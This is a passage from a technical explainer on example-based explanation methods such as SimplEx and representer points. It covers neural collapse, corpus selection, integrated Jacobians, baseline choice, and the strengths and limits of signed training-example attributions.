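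The choice of distance also affects which examples contribute at all. In Abadie and Shang's California data, the hull has 26,282 faces, each with its own group of states as corners. Changing only the relative importance of the predictors can move the blend between 226 of these faces.

### Near-duplicates

The weights can be mathematically unique and still unreliable when two corpus patients are almost identical. If Bill's representation is 0.01 away from another patient's, moving Bill's entire 66% weight to that patient shifts the blend by only 0.0066. One set of weights may fit slightly better, but a little noise or a few more search steps could reverse the order. If the other patient survived, the explanation would then be based entirely on survivors instead of mainly on Bill, who died.

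*Graph-Regularized Synthetic Control for Stable Counterfactual Estimation under Donor Redundancy* (Zhang, Chung and Talebpour, 2026) covers this problem in economics. They simulate 200 comparison units in ten clusters of similar units, so that many sets of weights fit almost equally well but can lead to different conclusions about a policy's effect. To address this, they add a penalty that pushes similar units towards similar weights. Their method also drops the constraint that the weights sum to one, which SimplEx requires, so the penalty would need changes before SimplEx could use it.

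A simpler precaution is to group near-identical patients and report each group's total weight. Moving weight between Bill and his near-twin doesn't change their total, so the total is much more stable than either patient's weight. The doctor can then look at how many patients in the group died, instead of relying on whichever one the search happened to give the most weight.

### Neural collapse

Training can itself create near-duplicates. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) reports that as training continues, the last-layer representations of each class cluster around their average. The class averages move towards equal distances from their common centre and equal angles from one another, like the corners of a regular simplex. This is called *neural collapse*. It differs from feature collapse, in which unfamiliar inputs get the same representations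 as familiar ones, although a network can show both.

If the collapse were complete, a corpus of 1,000 training digits would occupy only ten points in latent space. Those points are affinely independent, so the total weight of each digit class would be uniquely determined, but its division among the examples in that class would be arbitrary. Suppose a test image needed 90% sevens and 10% ones, and the corpus held 100 sevens. SimplEx starts with equal weights and treats identical representations the same way, so each seven would get 0.9%. Giving one seven the full 90% would fit just as well. A user who limited the explanation to a few examples would see particular sevens, even though the rest had the same latent representation.

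With only two classes, such as death and survival, the hull would be a line segment. Joe's position on it would be a single number, which carries the same information as the difference between his two scores. He would see a few patients from each outcome group but learn nothing more about which patients he resembles.

Real networks usually stop short of complete collapse. According to *MahaVar* (2026), reaching it takes prolonged training after the network has stopped making errors on its training set, but the trend appears earlier and in many kinds of network. The prostate cancer network went through its training data only five times and still made many errors, so it was probably far from collapse. The digit network that scored above 99% was more likely to be close. Collapse also describes the training examples, and *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) notes that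 it doesn't by itself imply a low error on new ones. New examples may not cluster as tightly, so a corpus drawn from outside the training set may preserve more differences between patients.

Collapse has mixed effects on the residual. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) explains that well-separated classes can make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect, while the same compression may remove the variety of features a network needs to handle new kinds of data. Earlier layers tend to be less compressed, but weights computed there would no longer rebuild the output scores.

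### Two doctors, two corpora

The choice of corpus can change how a user judges a prediction. Crabbé and colleagues imagine an American and a British doctor who use the same risk model, trained on American patients. Each doctor has a corpus of 1,000 patients from their own country, with the model's prediction and the true outcome for each patient. Both doctors look at British patients whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly.

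For one patient, the American and British explanations agree. In both, the model also misclassified most of the contributing patients, so both doctors have reason to doubt the prediction. For another patient, the explanations conflict. The American doctor sees patients with very similar features, all classified correctly, so the prediction looks sound. The British doctor is rightly suspicious, because the model misclassified the patient with the most weight in the British explanation.

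Crabbé and colleagues conclude that only the British corpus matters for this patient, because he is British. But the American corpus is also useful, because it shows that the model represents him much like some of the American patients it was trained on, so the problem isn't that he is unlike the training data. The British corpus shows that a similar British patient had a different outcome from the one the model predicted. Together, the two corpora suggest that a pattern the model learned from American patients fails for some British ones, which neither corpus would show alone.

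The two cases illustrate the check but don't show how often it works. Crabbé and colleagues picked patients whose predictions they knew to be wrong. To judge the method, a doctor would also need to know how often misclassified patients turn up in the explanations of *correct* predictions. This probably happens quite often. If the model is wrong about one corpus patient in seven and its errors are spread evenly, an explanation with five patients has a 54% chance of including at least one misclassified patient. One such patient with a small weight is weak evidence against a prediction, while several, or one with most of the weight, would be stronger evidence.

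### How a corpus can mislead

A corpus can be unhelpful by accident. In the American registry, 93.8% of the patients survived or died of something else, so a doctor who picked 100 patients at random from a similar practice would get only about six who died of prostate cancer. If Joe resembles patients who died, the explanation has few of them to draw on and may rely instead on survivors to whom the model gave high scores for death. The model would then look less reliable for patients like Joe than it is.

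The size of the corpus also matters. Adding a patient can enlarge the hull but never shrink it, so every residual either falls or stays the same. A doctor with 10,000 patients will see smaller residuals than a colleague with 100, even if the extra patients are no more relevant, so residuals from corpora of different sizes are not directly comparable. A larger corpus also means more near-duplicates, so there are more ways to distribute the weight.

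Someone could also choose the corpus to mislead. A company that sells a risk model might remove every patient the model got wrong from the corpus it supplies. SimplEx doesn't use labels, so it can't detect this. In a corpus of 1,000, other patients will often be close enough to take over the missing patients' weight, and the residuals may barely change. Even the explanations of the model's mistakes would then consist only of patients whose outcomes it predicted correctly. A selective corpus can therefore make a model appear more trustworthy than it is. Crabbé and colleagues overlooked this harm in the checklist that accompanies their paper, where they wrote that they saw no negative effect on society from making models more transparent.

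They leave a rigorous method for choosing the best corpus to future work. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) offers one possible starting point, although it deals with training examples and gradients instead of latent representations. It scores a small set of examples by how well they can jointly rebuild the gradient of the test example's loss, because the individually most influential examples may not be the most useful to a reader.

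Until such a method exists for SimplEx, a doctor can at least draw the corpus at random from all the relevant records before seeing the prediction, and find out how many of its members the model got wrong. Repeating the explanation with several random draws also takes little effort. If patients the model got wrong receive much of the weight in every draw, and far more than their share of the corpus, the doctor has a reason to doubt the prediction that doesn't depend on a single selection.

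## Which features of the examples matter

The corpus weights don't show which features make Joe resemble Bill. Crabbé and colleagues therefore added a second calculation to SimplEx, which divides each corpus example's contribution among its input features.

### The integrated Jacobian

The calculation needs a *baseline*, a reference input x⁰ with latent representation h⁰ = g(x⁰). Because the corpus weights sum to one, subtracting h⁰ from both sides of an exact corpus decomposition gives

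h − h⁰ = w₁(h₁ − h⁰) + w₂(h₂ − h⁰) + … + w_N(h_N − h⁰).

Each bracket is the shift from the baseline to one corpus example. To divide that shift among the features, SimplEx moves in a straight line from the baseline to the corpus example's input, x_c, changing all the features at once. After a fraction t of the way, the input is x⁰ + t(x_c − x⁰). Each small step pushes the latent representation a little, and the derivatives of g give every feature's share of the push. Adding up the pushes from feature i gives its *integrated Jacobian*:

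j(c,i) = (x_c,i − x⁰_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂x_i dt,

where the derivative is the one at the point x⁰ + t(x_c − x⁰). The published algorithm replaces the integral with 200 small steps.

The whole line matters because the derivative at a single point can mislead. In the earlier toy model, h = max(0, age − 70), the derivative at age 66 is zero, which suggests that age is irrelevant, but moving from 66 to 80 raises h by 10.

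In the prostate cancer network, j(c,i) is a list of 50 numbers for each feature of each corpus patient. Crabbé and colleagues reduce each list to one number by measuring how far it points in the direction of the test example's own shift:

p(c,i) = ⟨h − h⁰, j(c,i)⟩ / ⟨h − h⁰, h − h⁰⟩.

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. A positive p means the feature pushes from the baseline towards the test example, and a negative p means the opposite. Multiplying p by the corpus weight gives the feature's share of the explanation.

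Two sum rules hold when the corpus decomposition is exact:

- The sum of w_c × j(c,i) over all examples and features is h − h⁰.
- The sum of w_c × p(c,i) over all examples and features is 1.

The proof starts with the chain rule, which gives the rate at which g changes along the line as the sum over features of (x_c,i − x⁰_i) × ∂g/∂x_i. Integrating this from t = 0 to t = 1 gives the sum of the example's integrated Jacobians. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, this integral also equals the total change in g, h_c − h⁰. The weighted sum of these shifts is h − h⁰, which is the first rule. Projecting both sides onto h − h⁰ gives the second, because the projection of h − h⁰ onto itself is 1.

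Suppose a patient's latent representation has two coordinates, max(0, age − 70) and the PSA level. The baseline is an average patient aged 66 with a PSA of 8, at (0, 8). The corpus has two patients: Carl, aged 80 with a PSA of 12, at (10, 12), and Ned, aged 74 with a PSA of 6, at (4, 6). A test patient at (7, 9) is halfway between them, so each gets a weight of 0.5. The test patient's shift from the baseline is (7, 1).

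| Feature | Integrated Jacobian | Projection | Weight × projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl's age | (10, 0) | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| Carl's PSA | (0, 4) | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Ned's age | (4, 0) | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Ned's PSA | (0, −2) | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| Total | | | 1.00 |

Age accounts for 98% of the shift. Ned's PSA has a negative share because it is below average, while the test patient's is above average.

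### From representations to scores

Applying the last layer, l, to an integrated Jacobian gives an *integrated gradient*, a widely used measure of how much a feature contributes to an output score. This works because l is linear, so it can move outside both the derivative and the integral. Its constant term drops out because the derivative of a constant is zero.

If the score for death is 0.2 × (first coordinate) + 0.1 × (second coordinate) − 1, Carl's age contributes 2.0 and his PSA contributes 0.4. These add up to 2.4, the difference between his score of 2.2 and the average patient's −0.2.

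The shift can't be worked out from the change in the score, because many different shifts produce the same change. The signs also mean different things. A positive integrated gradient for Carl's age means that his age raises his score for death, while a positive projection means that his age moves him towards the test patient.

### The baseline changes the answer

Changing only the baseline's PSA from 8 to 0 raises PSA's total share in the example from 2% to 62% and lowers age's share from 98% to 38%. The network, the patients and the corpus weights stay the same. The first baseline compares Carl and Ned with an average patient, whose PSA is close to theirs, while the second compares them with someone whose PSA is 0.

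*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the baseline as a choice of what counts as the absence of a feature. For digits, Crabbé and colleagues chose an all-black image. Every pixel that is black in a corpus image then gets a share of exactly zero, because it doesn't differ from the baseline. The gaps on the left of a 3 therefore always get a share of zero, even though they help to distinguish it from an 8.

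Nobody can define a patient without any information, so the average of the training set stands in for one in the cancer data. This average patient can't exist, because the network's input has a separate yes-or-no entry for each treatment and the average patient receives a fraction of every one. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that an average state which never occurs may be a problem, since the model has not learned from anything like it.

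The choice of baseline can have a large effect in real networks too. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), integrated gradients scored 0.16 (higher is better) on 500 ImageNet photographs with a black image as the baseline, 0.27 with an image of the average colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the photograph. The integrated Jacobian follows the same kind of line, so it probably has the same weakness.

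*FRInGe* (2026) describes one remedy for integrated gradients, which is to average the results over many baselines from the data. SimplEx could do the same with real patients as baselines. The shares add up to 1 for each baseline, so their averages would too. The baselines could not be very close to the test patient in latent space, because the projection divides by the squared distance between them.

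### Blanking the important pixels

Crabbé and colleagues tested the projections on handwritten digits, using 500 corpus images and 100 test images. For each test image, they ranked the pixels of every corpus image by their projections, turned the top n pixels black and recomputed the residual. If the ranking is good, the damaged corpus should match the test image less well, so the residual should rise. They then repeated the test with pixels ranked by integrated gradients.

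Blackening only a few pixels raised the residual significantly more when the pixels were chosen using the projections than when they were chosen using integrated gradients. With many pixels, the two methods did equally well, perhaps because little of the digits was left either way.

The result supports using projections to explain a match in latent space. However, the test is biased towards them, because the residual measures distance in latent space, while integrated gradients only track the output scores. Crabbé and colleagues also didn't compare either ranking with randomly chosen pixels, so the test doesn't show how much better than chance the projections are.

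### A match for different reasons

The formula for the integrated Jacobian includes the corpus patient's features but not the test patient's. Two patients can have the same latent representation for different reasons, and the projections won't show that the reasons differ.

Suppose the latent representation h is a single number, max(0, age − 70) + PSA. A test patient aged 65 with a PSA of 20 has h = 20, and so does a corpus patient aged 80 with a PSA of 10. SimplEx gives the corpus patient a weight of 100%. The average patient has h = 8, and the corpus patient's age accounts for 10 of the 12 points by which he exceeds that, so SimplEx attributes 83% of the match to age. But the two men are 15 years apart, and all 12 of the test patient's extra points come from his PSA.

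A doctor could catch this by also computing the integrated Jacobian for the test patient. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (2023) combines the two calculations for networks that score the similarity of two inputs by multiplying their representations. It multiplies each feature's integrated Jacobian for one input by each feature's integrated Jacobian for the other. The results form a table of feature pairs whose entries add up to the similarity score if the baseline has zero similarity to every input. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) notes that the exact version requires fine-tuning the network, while an approximate version works on the unchanged network. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024) extends the method to pairs of images and captions.

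For the two patients above, the product of the shifts is 12 × 12 = 144, of which 120 comes from pairing the test patient's PSA with the corpus patient's age. A table like this would show the doctor that the network treats the men as alike even though they are not alike in any single feature.

### Features that make an input resemble a group

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, look for the features of the *test* example that make it resemble a chosen group. The user picks a corpus, such as 100 abnormal X-rays, and a *foil*, a set of examples for contrast, such as random training images. The method then computes

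(average similarity to the corpus) − (average similarity to the foil),

where similarity is the cosine of the angle between two latent representations. Any standard feature attribution method can divide this number among the test image's pixels.

Unlike in SimplEx, all members of the corpus count equally here, and only their average direction affects the result, so the explanation can't single out one patient like Bill.

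Lin and colleagues tested the pixel rankings by starting with a blurred image, restoring its pixels from the highest-ranked to the lowest, and tracking the probability of the corpus's class. With 50 X-rays, an attribution method that hides random parts of the image gave an average probability of 0.84 when the X-ray belonged to that class, compared with 0.70 for a method that looks only for pixels that preserve the image's own representation and 0.62 for a random order. When the X-ray belonged to the other class, the averages were 0.59, 0.33 and 0.41, respectively. The advantage appeared in nearly all their comparisons.

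Lin and colleagues didn't test the method by planting a *spurious* feature, one that goes with the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. The method could plausibly expose such a feature if it is visible in the test image, like a hospital's mark on an X-ray. One of their examples hints at this, because the pixels that made a picture recognisable as a parachute included the person hanging from it. But the method can't highlight something that the test image lacks, and they add that it can't explain a corpus about which the model has learned nothing.

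### Tracing a prediction to parts of the training data

A missing feature can cause a mistake. Bacha and George added a red square to the corner of the sheep pictures in a training set of sheep and cows. The network learned to use the square as a shortcut and often misclassified sheep without the square as cows. Grad-CAM, a common feature attribution method, highlighted the sheep in one such test image. It couldn't highlight the square, because the image didn't have one.

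*Training feature attribution* looks for the cause in the training images instead. Bacha and George compute the loss gradients for a training image and the test image, then take the cosine of the angle between them. A small training step on the training image should lower the test image's loss if the cosine is positive and raise it if the cosine is negative. They then differentiate the cosine with respect to the training image's pixels to find the pixels where a small change would affect it most. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with red squares, and the pixel maps highlighted the squares.

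SimplEx would probably miss this shortcut. If the network represents the unmarked sheep as a cow, the corpus weights will go mostly to cows, which have no squares to highlight. SimplEx would be more likely to find the shortcut with a cow that had a red square, because the corpus weights might then go to marked sheep. Dividing a sensitivity map of the test image among training examples, as Yeh and colleagues do, wouldn't reveal a missing square either.

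In a second experiment, Bacha and George put a coloured patch on between 0% and 100% of the dog pictures in a training set of dogs, ships and cars. As this share rose, the network mistook more ships with the patch for dogs, and more of the highlighted training pixels fell inside the patch. This is good evidence that the maps track the network's reliance on the patch, although the experiment used only five test images for each share. The test images in this experiment also had the patch, so ordinary feature attribution might have found it too.

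They also checked whether the highlighted pixels help the network learn. For 1,000 pairs of training and test images, they kept only some of the training image's pixels, trained the network on them for one more step and measured the loss on the test image. Keeping the top 10% lowered the loss by 0.16 on average, compared with 0.08 for a random 10%. Keeping the whole image lowered it by 0.22, so the highlighted pixels were useful but did not include everything that mattered.

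The idea comes from work on text. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) studied a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative and relied partly on ratings such as "8/10". Integrated gradients put a rating among the top five words for 78% of the test reviews. The figure for training feature attribution depended heavily on the version, ranging from 48% to 99% across the six tested.

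Pezeshkpour and colleagues also planted misleading words in the reviews and asked nine graduate students to find them. The students identified 47% of the words when they saw highlighted words in influential training reviews, and 32% when the highlighting was in the test review. With influential training reviews but no highlighting, they identified only 4% and mostly gave up early. The study is small, but the gap suggests that a list of examples alone is a poor tool for finding spurious features. Even with highlighting, the user needs test cases where the spurious feature affects the prediction, which Pezeshkpour and colleagues call the biggest caveat of their approach.

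For language models, some influence scores divide exactly among the words or word fragments of a training text, without a baseline. *dattri-LLM* (2026) explains that the gradient for a linear layer is a sum over positions in the text, so a score that multiplies this gradient by a fixed matrix is also a sum over positions. However, a position's share reflects more than its own word, because the model's internal activations there also carry information from the surrounding text.

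*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to models that process both images and text. The method re-expresses the model's internal activations as a small number of active features, trained to match connected image regions and the phrases that describe them. It then divides a training example's estimated influence among those features. In one test, removing the 256 features with the most influence changed 38% of the model's answers, compared with 8% for the 256 most active features.

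This shows that the features matter to the answers, but not that the training examples are responsible for them. Yao and colleagues list stronger checks that compare the results with retraining as future work. The choice of training examples was also much less stable than the choice of features. When they removed the image from the test input, the ranking of the features stayed broadly similar (correlations of 0.54 to 0.80), while the ranking of the training examples largely reversed (−0.56 to −0.80).

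## Splitting the output score into signed training contributions

The representer theorem of Yeh and colleagues splits each output score into one term per training example, called the example's *representer value*. Unlike corpus weights, representer values can be negative. The proof takes a few lines of calculus.

### The derivation

Let v be the list of 50 weights that the last layer of the prostate cancer network uses to compute the score for death. A patient with latent representation h gets the score v·h, where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. (To include the constant, give every representation an extra coordinate that always equals 1.) The theorem assumes that training minimises the average loss on the n training examples plus a penalty on large weights:

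(L₁ + L₂ + … + L_n)/n + λ‖v‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

1. At a *stationary point*, the gradient of this total is zero. The penalty's gradient is 2λv, so the average gradient of the losses plus 2λv must equal zero.
2. The loss on example i depends on v only through that example's own score, s_i = v·h_i. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is therefore ∂L_i/∂s_i, the rate at which the loss rises with the score, times h_i.
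3. Solving for v gives v = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_n h_n, where α_i = −(∂L_i/∂s_i)/(2λn).
4. Taking the dot product of both sides with the test representation h gives v·h = α₁(h₁·h) + α₂(h₂·h) + … + α_n(h_n·h).

The left side is the test patient's score, and each term on the right is a representer value. A representer value is large when the training example resembles the test example and changing the training example's score would still lower the loss on it.

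Suppose there is one latent coordinate and two training examples. The first has h = 1 and a target score of 4, and the second has h = 2 and a target score of 0.5. The loss is half the squared error, and λ is 1.25. The best weight is v = 0.5, which gives scores of 0.5 and 1. The first score is 3.5 too low and the second is 0.5 too high, so dividing by 2λn = 5 gives α₁ = 0.7 and α₂ = −0.1. A test example at h = 4 gets a score of 0.5 × 4 = 2. The first training example contributes 0.7 × 1 × 4 = 2.8 to this score and the second contributes −0.1 × 2 × 4 = −0.8, which add up to 2.

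These contributions differ from leave-one-out effects. Subtracting the second example's −0.8 would leave a score of 2.8, but deleting the example and refitting v gives a score of about 4.6, because the first example's α changes too. In a real network, deleting an example and retraining would also change g. The theorem assumes fixed latent representations, so a representer value excludes the example's effect on them.

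The theorem holds at any stationary point, even if the network isn't the best possible one, and the proof uses only the gradient for the last layer. The condition is easier to meet than it sounds because, with g held fixed, fitting the last layer is a convex problem under the usual losses.

### Examples that raise or lower a score

Yeh and colleagues call training examples with positive representer values *excitatory* and those with negative values *inhibitory*. For a photograph of a rhino, the strongest inhibitory examples were similar-looking elephants and zebras, which lowered the score for "rhino".

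For a binary classifier trained with cross-entropy loss, α_i = (y_i − p_i)/(2λn), where y_i is 1 if the patient died and 0 if the patient survived, and p_i is the predicted probability of death. For a patient who died and whose predicted probability was 90%, α_i is 0.1/(2λn). For a survivor whose predicted probability was 40%, it is −0.4/(2λn), which is four times as large in magnitude. Examples that the network fits perfectly have an α_i of zero.

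In many networks, including the prostate cancer one, the last hidden layer replaces negative numbers with zero, so h_i·h can't be negative. As a result, every training patient who died contributes a positive amount or zero to the death score, and every survivor contributes a negative amount or zero. The sign therefore only repeats the patient's outcome, and the useful information is in the size of the contribution.

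### Networks trained without the penalty

Many networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, and retraining one with a penalty could produce a network that behaves differently. Yeh and colleagues therefore keep g and refit only the last layer to reproduce the original network's probabilities, with the squared penalty added. A small λ allows a closer copy but can make the fitting slower.

The test used VGG-16, an image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The refit took less than a minute, and the correlation between the original and rebuilt probabilities was almost 1. However, most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so the correlation mainly shows that the two networks agree on the easy images.

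The refit also changes what α measures. The original network's probability, q_i, replaces the label, so α_i becomes (q_i − p_i)/(2λn), where p_i is now the refitted network's probability. Each training example's α is therefore proportional to the refitted layer's error in copying the original network on that example, and the labels no longer enter the calculation directly.

### The experiments of 2018

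Yeh and colleagues trained a network on photographs of animals, and it misclassified 15 of the 181 antelopes in the test set, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among the strongest inhibitory examples for "antelope". Each of the four showed an antelope with another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant, and was labeled as the other animal. Yeh and colleagues concluded that the network had learned from these labels to suppress the antelope score when a small antelope appears alongside a larger object.

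This diagnosis is plausible, and the labels were worth fixing. But the researchers didn't correct the four labels and retrain the network to see whether the mistakes went away. The inhibitory examples also explain only why the antelope score was low, not why deer scored higher than all the other animals.

In another experiment, they flipped 40% of the labels in a set of car and horse images, which reduced the accuracy of a logistic regression classifier to 55%. A simulated user then checked the images in order of α's size and corrected the wrong labels. Checking in this order uncovered about as many wrong labels as using influence functions, but gave higher test accuracy after retraining on the corrected data. Both methods beat a random order.

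We can learn little about the decomposition from this result, though. For an image's own label, α is proportional to one minus the model's probability for that label, so sorting by α is the same as sorting by training loss. The simulated user could have found the same errors by checking the images with the highest loss.

Speed was a clearer advantage. After a one-off fit of about 7 seconds, computing the representer values of all training images for one CIFAR-10 test image took 0.10 seconds on average. Influence functions took 267 seconds per test image. For the animal photographs, representer values took 0.19 seconds per test image after a 12-second fit, and influence functions took 173 seconds. Once the α's are known, each representer value needs only a dot product and a multiplication, whereas the influence calculation required second derivatives of the loss. These timings are for 2018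 software, so they don't show how large the gap is today.

### Why the sum failed in the SimplEx experiment

When Crabbé and colleagues used the theorem as a baseline for SimplEx, its R² for the output scores was about −66 million on the prostate cancer data and −7.2 on the digits, partly because they summed only the terms for the corpus. They also suggest that the networks had not reached a stationary point.

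If training in the toy example stops at v = 0.6 instead of at the stationary point, v = 0.5, the network gives the test example a score of 2.4, but the representer values add up to only 1.6. In general, the error in the sum is the leftover gradient's dot product with h, divided by 2λ, so a small λ turns a slight failure to converge into a large error.

The penalty λ for the prostate cancer network was 0.00001, so dividing by 2λ means multiplying by 50,000. For the digits, λ was 0.1 and the factor was 5. This probably accounts for much of the difference between the two results, though Crabbé and colleagues don't list it as a cause.

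The factor of 50,000 also makes leaving out training examples much more harmful. The positive and negative terms have to cancel almost perfectly to give an ordinary score, and the terms from 100 patients drawn at random from 35,700 won't cancel that well. If (y_i − p_i)(h_i·h) is typically about 2 in size, with either sign, the average over 100 random patients would be off by about 0.2, which becomes an error of 10,000 in the score. If the real scores vary by one or two units, R² will be tens of millions below zero, as it was in the experiment.

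The comparison therefore shows conditions under which the representer theorem does not apply, but it does not disprove the theorem. It also omitted the refitting step, which is meant to bring the last layer to a stationary point. The result is still a fair argument for SimplEx when the user has only a small corpus, because the representer theorem cannot be used to rebuild a score from 100 patients chosen by a doctor.

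### The same examples for every prediction

Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021) raise a more serious objection in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*. They explained four test images that the network had put in the same class, and all four explanations had the same top three training images in the same order. Such an explanation describes the class rather than the individual image.

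The formula makes it likely that test images from the same class will have similar rankings of training examples. A training example's α is the same for every test example, so only the similarity h_i·h can change the ranking. If the network gives all the images in a class nearly the same latent representation, as it does under neural collapse, the similarities and the ranking barely change between them. This may partly explain the antelope result. The four training images appeared for all 12 mistakes, but they might have appeared for other antelopes too.

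Sui and colleagues also explained one image four times, with λ ranging from 0.00001 to 0.1, and the top training images changed. Some sensitivity to λ is unsurprising, because the α's in a refitted network come from small differences between the original and the copy. But this sensitivity means the user's choice of penalty partly determines the explanation.

Their repair does without the penalty. It starts from the trained last-layer weights, v, and takes one small step in the direction that raises the loss, arriving at nearby weights v*. A first-order approximation of the gradient then recovers v from v*:

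v ≈ v* − (1/n) × H⁻¹(∇L₁ + ∇L₂ + … + ∇L_n),

where ∇L_i is the loss gradient of example i at v*, and H is the table of second derivatives of the average loss. Taking the dot product with h splits the score among the training examples again. Each one gets an equal share of v*·h plus a correction that depends on its own gradient.

With this method, test images from the same class had different top training images, and changing the step size hardly affected the rankings. After checking 40% of the training data, it had also found 3% more wrong labels than the original method among car and horse images (about 60 images) and about 1% more among film reviews.

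However, this repair loses most of the original decomposition's appeal. Because v* is only a small step from v, nearly all of the score is split equally among the training examples. The corrections, which determine the ranking, add up to no more than the effect of that small step. They behave more like influence scores than like shares of the output score, and Sui and colleagues found that the top-ranked examples closely matched those from influence functions.

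### Axioms for signed contributions

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample Based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, approach the choice of method from the other end. They list properties that a good explanation should have and work out which formulas satisfy them. They propose six axioms:

- *Efficiency*: the contributions of the training examples add up to the model's output.
- *Self-explanation*: a training example that contributes nothing to its own prediction contributes nothing to any other.
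- *Symmetric zero*: if two training examples each contribute to their own predictions, and one contributes nothing to the other's, the reverse also holds.
- *Symmetric cycle*: multiplying the contributions around a loop, such as from Bill to Max to Tom and back to Bill, gives the same result in both directions.
- *Continuity*: a tiny change in the test example causes only a tiny change in the contributions.
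- *Irreducibility*: the table of contributions among any group of training examples has a determinant of at least zero. This is a technical condition that makes the similarity measure behave like a dot product.

They prove that a method satisfies the last five exactly when every contribution has the form α_i × K(x_i, x). Here α_i is a *global importance* that depends only on the training example, and K is a *kernel*, a symmetric measure of similarity between the two inputs. Methods of this form are called *generalized representers*. They also satisfy efficiency if the model is a weighted sum of such similarities. Otherwise, the contributions can only approximate the output.

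Representer values have this form, with h_i·h as the kernel. Influence functions do too, if they measure the change in the prediction rather than in the loss. TracIn, which sums gradient similarities from several stages of training, uses a different kernel at each stage, so Tsai and colleagues treat it as an extension. The axioms rule out giving equal weight to the five nearest patients and none to the rest, because a tiny change in Joe's representation could replace one of the five.

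The axioms leave open both the kernel and the global importance, so two methods can satisfy all of them and pick entirely different examples. The symmetric cycle axiom is also hard to justify except as a step towards the formula. The formula itself shares the feature that caused trouble for the original method. Each training example's global importance is the same for every test example, so only the kernel can make an explanation specific to a test example.

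Tsai and colleagues therefore compared several kernels. One alternative to the last-layer kernel is the *neural tangent kernel*, which is the dot product of two examples' score gradients with respect to all the network's parameters. Two inputs are similar under this kernel if adjusting the parameters to raise one's score would also raise the other's. They also tried a *tracking* version of α, which accumulates an example's loss derivatives throughout training.

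To compare the methods, they removed the training examples that each method ranked as most negative for a test prediction, up to 10% of the training set, and retrained the network. If the ranking is right, the prediction score should rise. The table shows the average rise for small networks on two-class tasks.

| Method | Digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | Toxic comments | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
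| Random removal | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Representer points | 2.51 | 1.65 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Influence functions | 2.56 | 3.02 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| TracIn | 4.20 | 2.84 | 1.59 | 2.18 |
| Tangent kernel with tracking | 3.52 | 3.26 | 2.08 | 2.56 |

The original representer points did well on digits but were only slightly better than random removal on toxic comments. Influence functions, which also used only the last layer on text, did about as badly there. With tracking in both cases, switching from the last-layer kernel to the tangent kernel raised the result from 1.34 to 2.08 for toxic comments and from 2.26 to 3.26 for photographs. The last layer alone seems to miss much of what the network learned from each example.

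Tracking the loss derivatives during training also helped. With the tangent kernel fixed, it scored 3.52 on digits, compared with 2.41 for derivatives taken from the finished network. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the final derivatives carry less information because the loss flattens out by the end of training.

This test measures the effect of removing examples, so a method could split the score exactly and still do badly on it. The results are most relevant to users who plan to delete or correct training data.

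### Replacing the whole network with a kernel model

The tangent kernel can also be used to approximate the whole network with a sum over training examples. *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (Engel, Wang and colleagues, 2023) fits a *kernel surrogate*, a simpler model whose score for each class is a weighted sum of the test example's similarities to all the training examples, plus a constant. Each training example's contribution is its weight times its similarity, plus an equal share of the constant. The paper's main kernel is a tangent kernel with the lengths of the gradients divided out, so that an example with unusually large gradients can't dominate.

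The contributions add up exactly to the surrogate's score, but they explain the network only if the surrogate behaves like it. The surrogate learns from the training labels rather than the network's outputs, so its faithfulness needs checking. Engel and colleagues compared how the two models rank test examples by the probability of the correct class. The rank correlation was at least 0.70 in all eight of their main experiments, which ranged from small digit classifiers to BERT, a language model. A value of 0.70 means that the two models order about 85% of all pairs of test examples the same way. This is close agreement, but the surrogate could still misrepresent the network on many individual predictions.

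The last-layer kernel did worse, with a correlation of 0.63 for an image classifier and 0.52 for BERT, compared with 0.78 and 0.81 for the tangent kernel. The difference was much greater in a backdoor experiment, where a tenth of the training images were given a yellow square and relabeled as a chosen class. A test image was flagged as tampered with if at least three of its five most similar training images had been. The tangent kernel was almost perfect, but fewer than 2% of the images flagged using the last-layer kernel had been tampered with. The network assigns tampered images and ordinary members of the chosen class to the same class, so training may do little to separate them in the last layer.

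Computing the full tangent kernel on a single graphics processor took 389 hours for the image classifier and 1,200 hours for BERT. Compressing the gradients with random projections reduced these times to about 67 and 22 minutes, with only a small loss of faithfulness.

In every prediction Engel and colleagues examined, the score came from small contributions by very many training examples, and even the largest contributed little compared with the rest. They conclude that showing users only the top few images can be misleading. This is a problem for any method that presents a short list, because a doctor shown five patients will naturally assume that they account for most of the score.

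However, the number of examples that matter depends partly on the surrogate. Engel and colleagues attribute the even spread to dividing out the gradient lengths. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) gets the opposite result by refitting the last layer as a *support vector machine*, a classifier whose loss is zero for every training example that it classifies correctly by a wide enough margin. The derivative of the loss is then zero too, so these examples contribute nothing, and only those near or on the wrong side of the boundary remain. The explanation is shorter because of the choice of loss, and the original network may have depended on many more examples.

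*Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High Dimensional Models* extends the theorem to penalties that push many weights to exactly zero or keep a weight matrix low-rank. With these penalties, similarity between examples depends only on the directions the model still uses.

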